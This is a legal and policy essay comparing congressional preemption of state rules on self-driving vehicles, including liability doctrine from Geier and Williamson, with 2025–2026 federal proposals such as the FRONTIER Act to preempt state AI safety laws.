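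A last attempt in December 2018 offered substantial concessions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of Safety Improvements & Additional Edits* (2018) describes a new staff draft that limited arbitration clauses for deaths and injuries until a federal standard covered the matter in dispute. The draft also dropped the words "subject to" from the protection for lawsuits and stated that states kept their authority over traffic law and the operation of vehicles. According to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*, the trial lawyers first said they could support the language on arbitration and preemption but later dropped their support.

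Other opponents had always been more concerned with other issues than with arbitration. Senator Richard Blumenthal told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that many provisions still did too little to protect consumers. Privacy groups complained that the draft would preempt state laws on personal data, according to the Consumer Federation of America. On December 19 Thune declared the bill dead for that Congress. *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now* (Dodge 2018) attributes the failure to Democrats' objections on privacy, safety and preemption.

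The dispute over arbitration probably lost the bill votes it needed late in 2018, but the concern about safety and preemption lasted from the first holds to the end. That concern was also the hardest to meet, because the sponsors could not supply a federal safety standard that NHTSA had not written, whereas they could add a paragraph on arbitration.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Representative Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who had brought the 2017 bill to the House floor, introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390) on February 5, 2026. The bill partly answers the old objection by giving manufacturers a federal duty in exchange for preemption. Before selling a self-driving vehicle, a company would have to develop a safety case showing that the system will not pose an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The safety case would have to describe the system's sensors, backups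 and operating conditions and explain how the system meets a list of competencies, including responding to pedestrians, emergency crews and school buses, obeying traffic law, and reaching a safe stop when the trip cannot continue.

However, the manufacturer would choose the criteria for judging its own system and would give NHTSA the safety case only on request. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to issue a standard requiring safety cases. If it missed the deadline, it would only have to explain the delay to Congress. The preemption clause would apply even before NHTSA issued the standard. A state could not prohibit, "in whole or in part," the sale or introduction into interstate commerce of a vehicle whose manufacturer had developed a safety case, even if no official had read it.

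States would also lose the power to make manufacturers report crashes to them. Companies would report serious crashes to a national repository, generally within 30 days, and state agencies could get the information from there. For at least five years companies would also report the miles their systems drive each quarter. This would improve on the present federal order, under which NHTSA counts crashes without knowing the mileage.

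The bill preserves state authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections, congestion, insurance, general consumer protection and the environment. Unlike the 2017 House bill, it does not list licensing, so California's permits could be challenged. If the DMV refused a company its first deployment permit, the company could argue that the state was prohibiting in part what the bill allows. The November order against Waymo would be easier to defend, because it concerns where cars already in service may drive, and the DMV could call that traffic law.

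Under H.R. 7390, meeting the bill's safety-case requirement does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The bill omits the broader sentence from 2017 about not preempting common-law claims. Instead of raising the cap on exemptions, it would bar federal standards from requiring manual controls in a vehicle designed to drive itself at all times, provided that passengers could order it to stop safely and then get out.

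A House subcommittee approved the bill on February 10 by 12 votes to 11, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as a sponsor. Supporters argued that companies cannot build a national business under differing state laws. Opponents objected to preempting states before federal standards had been shown to work. State laws do differ, as California and Texas show, but California's permits had not prevented Waymo from expanding across much of the state. The opponents described the bill accurately, since its preemption depends on a document that the manufacturer writes and need not show to anyone unless NHTSA asks.

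### The committee votes of May 2026

In May the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 48 to 1 to approve a wider vehicle safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), which contained no major self-driving provisions. Three months earlier, the subcommittee had split almost evenly. The difference suggests that members disagreed much more about self-driving cars and state power than about vehicle safety in general.

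A different committee, House Transportation and Infrastructure, handled driverless trucks. On May 21 and 22 it considered the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill, and approved it 62 to 2, Holland & Knight (2026) reports. The bill would create a federal safety standard for trucks and other commercial vehicles that have an automated driving system and operate across state lines, according to Overdrive's *Parking, predatory truck leasing, ELD certification*. According to the law firm Sidley, the manufacturer of a driverless truck would normally take on the duties of a human driver while the system was driving. The bill would not change strict liability under state or federal law.

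That approach gives someone injured by a driverless truck an obvious defendant, which may have made the federal framework easier for both parties to accept. But the 62 to 2 vote was on a huge spending bill, and members who disliked the trucking provisions had many other reasons to support it. A tracker by the Association of Metropolitan Planning Organizations (AMPO, 2026) shows that votes on individual amendments were closer. The committee voted 36 to 28 to protect companies that rent or lease trucks from liability for leaving out optional safety equipment that federal standards do not require. It rejected an amendment to temporarily require a human operator aboard automated commercial vehicles carrying public transportation passengers.

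By December 2026 none of these bills had become law. The full House never debated or voted on BUILD, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote was unlikely in the few working days left. The Senate had also moved slowly, partly because several committees share responsibility for the bill. The SELF DRIVE Act and the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act had no reported floor vote. All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass them before then. Democrats will then take control of the House, and Rick Larsen is expected to chair the transportation committee. He wants to use BUILD as the starting point for a new bill, so the trucking framework has a reasonable chance of returning.

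### Turning "does not exempt" into "exempts"

The bills on self-driving vehicles kept the saving clause, but the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act would reverse it for all vehicles. Under the new wording, compliance with a federal standard "exempts" a person from common-law liability "for failure to exceed such standard." Senators Deb Fischer and Cynthia Lummis introduced the Senate version (S. 5336) on August 6, 2026. Representative Mike Flood introduced the House version (H.R. 10050) the same day with three other Republicans, including Jay Obernolte of California. Representative Brian Mast had drafted the same change in May as an amendment to BUILD.

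The new wording would have blocked the claim in *Williamson*. FMVSS 208 allowed the lap belt in Thanh Williamson's seat, so her family was suing Mazda for failing to exceed the standard. Neither DOT's reason for giving manufacturers a choice nor its finding that shoulder belts were safer would have mattered. According to Sen. Deb Fischer's office, people could still sue over manufacturing defects, breach of warranty or a failure to meet the federal standard. The Williamsons could therefore have sued if the lap belt had torn, but not because Mazda had chosen a lap belt.

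Suppose a robotaxi's software fails to recognize a line of cones and the car hits a road worker. No federal standard covers how software responds to cones, so the worker's suit against the company should go ahead. The car's compliance with the federal brake standard should not help the company, because the worker's complaint is that the software never applied the brakes.

This protection would shrink as NHTSA wrote standards for driving. Once a car had passed a federal work-zone test, its maker could claim immunity from a suit arguing that the car should have handled work zones better. The bill could also interact badly with H.R. 7390 if both became law. H.R. 7390's protection for lawsuits covers the initial duty to develop a safety case but does not mention the later federal standard requiring one. A company could therefore argue that completing its safety case satisfied the standard and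 that any claim of defective software demanded more than the standard required. The combined text would give the company a basis for this argument, though a court might well reject it.

The truckers' main argument for the bill is predictability. The American Trucking Associations argues in *ATA Backs Bill to Preserve Universal Vehicle Safety Regs* (2026) that NHTSA weighs engineering data, costs and public comments before it sets a standard, while a jury looks back at one crash. A company can buy equipment that meets every federal rule and learn years later that a jury thinks it should have bought something else. Supporters add that large verdicts raise insurance costs and freight prices, which consumers end up paying. Carmakers also back the bill through their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation.

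The complaint about hindsight has some merit, especially for a trucking company that did not design the equipment. The American Trucking Associations is less convincing when it blames "an ambiguity in current law." The saving clause is plainly worded, and all eight justices who heard *Williamson* let the suit proceed, so the bill would change the policy rather than clarify it.

It would also give every federal standard the same power to block lawsuits, whatever the agency's reasons for it. In *Geier* the agency deliberately sought a mix of restraints, while in *Williamson* it let manufacturers choose the type of belt because of cost, yet both standards would block lawsuits equally. The federal rule did not require shoulder belts in seats like Thanh Williamson's until 2007, five years after she died. Before that, injured passengers and their families would have borne losses that present law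 allows them to recover from the manufacturer.

Representative Troy Nehls proposed a narrower remedy, an amendment to BUILD that would have barred only punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, and only for trailers whose rear guards met federal standards. The amendment would have let DOT extend the protection to other standards that balance competing safety risks, a criterion close to the distinction the Supreme Court drew between *Geier* and *Williamson*. The committee that approved BUILD by 62 to 2 rejected the amendment, 34 to 30.

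## What the car precedent shows about overriding state AI laws

Congress's proposals to override state AI laws have followed much the same sequence as its proposals on state rules for self-driving cars. The first proposals would have displaced state law without replacing it. Later ones combined preemption with federal duties, and the newest would let states set stricter rules than the federal government does.

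### From a moratorium to a federal floor

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without imposing any federal duty on developers. The Senate softened the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, then removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. In November a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing another proposed ban, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026).

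On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and this one imposed no safety duty on developers. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

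In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models would have had to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and hire a licensed private verifier if their revenue exceeded $500 million.

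*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would turn the main ideas of three state laws on frontier models (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) into national standards. The draft would displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to summarize their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling."

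Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The preemption would not expire, unlike the one in the June draft.

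Larger developers would have more federal duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on it. Developers that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Those that had spent $10 billion would need a licensed verifier to assess them continually. Both higher tiers also have a revenue test. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

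*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

On November 19 Trahan released revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would make the federal rule a floor by keeping stronger state standards. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a SAFE AI Act, with mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority over dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy, a Republican, says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors have not yet published a bill. In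 *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

Trahan's office cites the children's online privacy law COPPA and the Clean Air Act as examples of the cooperation between federal and state enforcers that it wants for AI. It does not mention the Safety Act, but that law is still a useful comparison because courts have spent decades working out what its clauses do. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July is the best text to compare it with, since it is a complete bill.

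### Preemption before the federal rules exist

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would apply from enactment, whereas the Safety Act's applies only once a federal standard is in effect. The Commerce Department would then have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that license. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that preemption would start immediately, while a market for outside assurance would take years to develop.

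The size of the gap depends on whether the bill overrides existing state laws or only new ones. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over new state laws. If "new" means passed after enactment, California, New York and Illinois would keep their current laws and lose little. But the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such obligations, which suggests that it covers existing laws too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes the clause as "aimed at" those three states' statutes. If the bill does cover existing laws, California's disclosure rules could lapse a year before any developer had to publish a federal framework.

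A second gap would not close with time. The preemption clause protects any company that builds an AI model, but the federal duties apply only from a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. A state could not require a developer below that threshold to report the theft of a dangerous model, and no federal rule would require it either. Commerce could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if better training methods made smaller models dangerous. Congress could close both gaps by copying the Safety Act's condition, so that federal law would preempt a state duty only once a federal duty on the same subject applied to the same developer.

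The June draft had this problem with watermarks. It would have displaced part of California's requirement and asked a federal standards agency to develop voluntary standards instead. The 2017 car bills took a similar approach. The three-year limit would have made the loss temporary, but AI could change a lot in that time.

### Development and use

The line between driving and vehicle design blurred once software did the driving. The equivalent line for AI, between developing a model and using it, was blurred from the start, because the same company often trains a model and runs the service people use, and much of what the service does comes from the model's training.

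Trahan's office, for example, treats the watermarking duty in SB 942 as regulation of development. But a system can add a watermark when it generates a picture for a customer, so California could call the duty a rule about use. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, also questions where the June draft draws the line between the two.

The FRONTIER Act depends less on the line because it preempts state law only in its three areas. It lets states regulate use through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy law, among others, as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers regarding training, evaluation or release. It separately preserves laws that protect minors.

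Suppose a state required every chatbot to refuse to help plan a cyberattack. That rule would govern what the service does for users, though a developer might have to retrain its model to comply. Because the rule does not concern disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, the express preemption clause would not reach it. Oddly, the clause would stop California from requiring a developer to publish its safety tests, but not from requiring a particular safeguard. To challenge such a requirement, the developer would have to argue obstacle preemption.

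States would also have less practical control over AI than they have over robotaxis. California could order Waymo off its freeways because the cars needed a state permit. A state has no comparable permit to suspend when its residents use an AI model over the internet. It can more easily regulate the hospitals, schools and employers that use these models.

### Which lawsuits survive

The June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, including product liability claims. The FRONTIER Act omits that sentence but preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, a description that fits ordinary negligence and product liability law. It also gives licensed verifiers immunity from suits over catastrophic harm, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Developers get no immunity, so a court could reasonably infer that Congress expected people to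 keep suing them. Most claims that a model's design was defective should therefore survive the express preemption clause.

Claims about warnings are more exposed to preemption. The bill bars any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new disclosure duties about catastrophic risk. The saving clause defeated Honda's express preemption argument in *Geier*, but without such a clause, "requirement" can cover much more. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that "requirements" in the federal law on medical devices included tort duties. If the victims of an AI-assisted attack argued that the developer should have warned the public how easily users could bypass its safeguards, the developer could call that a new disclosure requirement. The victims would answer that the duty to warn applies to everyone who sells a product, and either side could win.

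Restoring the June sentence would remove most of this doubt, but it would leave obstacle preemption in place under *Geier*. To protect every suit, the bill would have to state that common-law claims survive even if they interfere with the purposes of a federal rule.

Obernolte also sponsors the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act. He may not want similar limits on lawsuits over AI, since the June draft he wrote with Trahan preserved product liability.

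### A suit over the safety method not chosen

Suppose the FRONTIER Act becomes law and Commerce issues a rule on preventing models from helping to make biological weapons. The rule lets developers remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or run a separate filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. One developer chooses to train its model to refuse. An attacker tricks the model into helping make a toxin, then releases it. An injured bystander sues, claiming the model was defective because it had no filter.

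The developer could have added a filter without breaking the federal rule, so the two duties do not directly conflict. As in the airbag and shoulder belt cases, the suit would only take away an option that the federal rule allowed. The court would ask whether preserving that option was a significant objective of the rule.

*Geier* would favor the developer if Commerce's reasoning resembled Secretary Dole's. Commerce might have explained that nobody yet knew which method worked best and that it wanted all three in use for a few years to compare them. It might also have feared that mandatory filters would block so much legitimate biology that researchers would move to models with no safeguards, much as DOT feared that the public would rebel against airbags. A verdict for the bystander would push every developer to add a filter immediately, which would defeat the plan to keep all three methods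 in use.

*Williamson* would favor the bystander if Commerce had thought filters safer, encouraged developers to use them, and left them optional only because checking every answer was expensive. The facts of the attack could be identical in both cases. The result would turn on what Commerce wrote when it issued the rule:

| Commerce's explanation | Closest car example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
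| Developers should try different methods so that Commerce can compare them | Mix of restraints in *Geier* | Suit blocked |
| Compulsory filters would drive users to models without safeguards | Fear of backlash in *Geier* | Suit probably blocked |
| Filters work best but cost too much to require | Shoulder belts in *Williamson* | Suit proceeds |
| Developers may choose, with no reason given | Justice Sotomayor's view of bare options | Suit proceeds |
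| Filters create a security weakness, so developers must not use them | Windshield that must stay in place | Suit blocked by direct conflict |

The bill describes Commerce's rules as "minimum requirements," but similar wording in the Safety Act did not keep Alexis Geier's suit from being preempted. Commerce could help injured people by stating in the rule that it does not intend to limit liability. An administration that wanted to shield developers could instead have the rule say that it aims to encourage variety in safety measures. The department would have considerable influence over lawsuits, even though the bill never mentions them.

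The bill tells Commerce to set requirements for frameworks, meaning a company's procedures for managing risk. The bystander could also argue that if the rule only told developers to document whichever safeguard they used, it would be difficult to show that Commerce had a plan for the mix of safeguards across the industry.

### Standards, recalls and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce different powers from NHTSA, which sets standards and can order recalls. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would regulate frameworks and license verifiers but would not set a pass mark for models. A verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This resembles the safety case in the 2026 SELF DRIVE Act, except that an outside verifier would examine the company's work and report to the government at least every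 six months.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violations could cost $10 million a day. This power is in some ways stronger than a recall, because it covers models still in development or used only inside the company.

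Commerce's emergency power is much narrower than NHTSA's in another way, because the definition requires a single large incident. NHTSA can act on a defect that kills one person at a time, but Commerce could not issue an emergency order against a chatbot that harmed its users one by one, however many it harmed in total. State law and tort suits would have to deal with those harms. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the June draft as written but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step." The July bill narrowed the preemption and strengthened the federal powers.

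Recalling an AI model would also work differently. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people have copies that it can't retrieve. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. That would help with a model on the company's servers, but probably not with copies on other people's computers.

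### Where the comparison weakens

Cars are physical goods that states register, and regulators can count their crashes per mile driven. AI has no obvious equivalent of a mile, and catastrophes are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports the Obernolte-Trahan approach but concedes that the tests needed to call a model safe "don't exist yet."

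That uncertainty makes a federal ceiling risky, because Congress could lock in weak safeguards and stop states from trying others. An AI agency could also honestly say that it wanted a variety of safeguards until it knew which worked best, and a developer could quote that statement in court to argue for preemption.

The best argument for preemption is that the same AI model serves the whole country, so if California dictated how to train it, Texans would get the Californian version. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, defends the FRONTIER Act as offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork." Carmakers make a similar complaint, but they can build a different version for one state, while retraining a frontier model for one state would rarely make sense.

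This argument is strong for rules about training and much weaker for rules about disclosure. A developer can send California an extra report without changing the model that people in Texas use. Yet disclosure, auditing and incident reporting are the areas the FRONTIER Act would take from the states. Duplicate audits cost money and could expose security secrets, so uniformity has some value. But these drawbacks seem small compared with the risk of leaving a developer with no such duty at all until federal rules take effect.

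Tort suits may also do less to improve safety in AI than they did for seatbelts. The Williamsons could sue a solvent manufacturer over a single death, and similar suits gave carmakers a reason to install better belts before a federal rule required them. If a model contributed to thousands of deaths, its developer could owe more than it could pay. The threat of a verdict deters a company less when it couldn't pay the full damages, so for the worst risks it matters more that state or federal governments can require safeguards beforehand.
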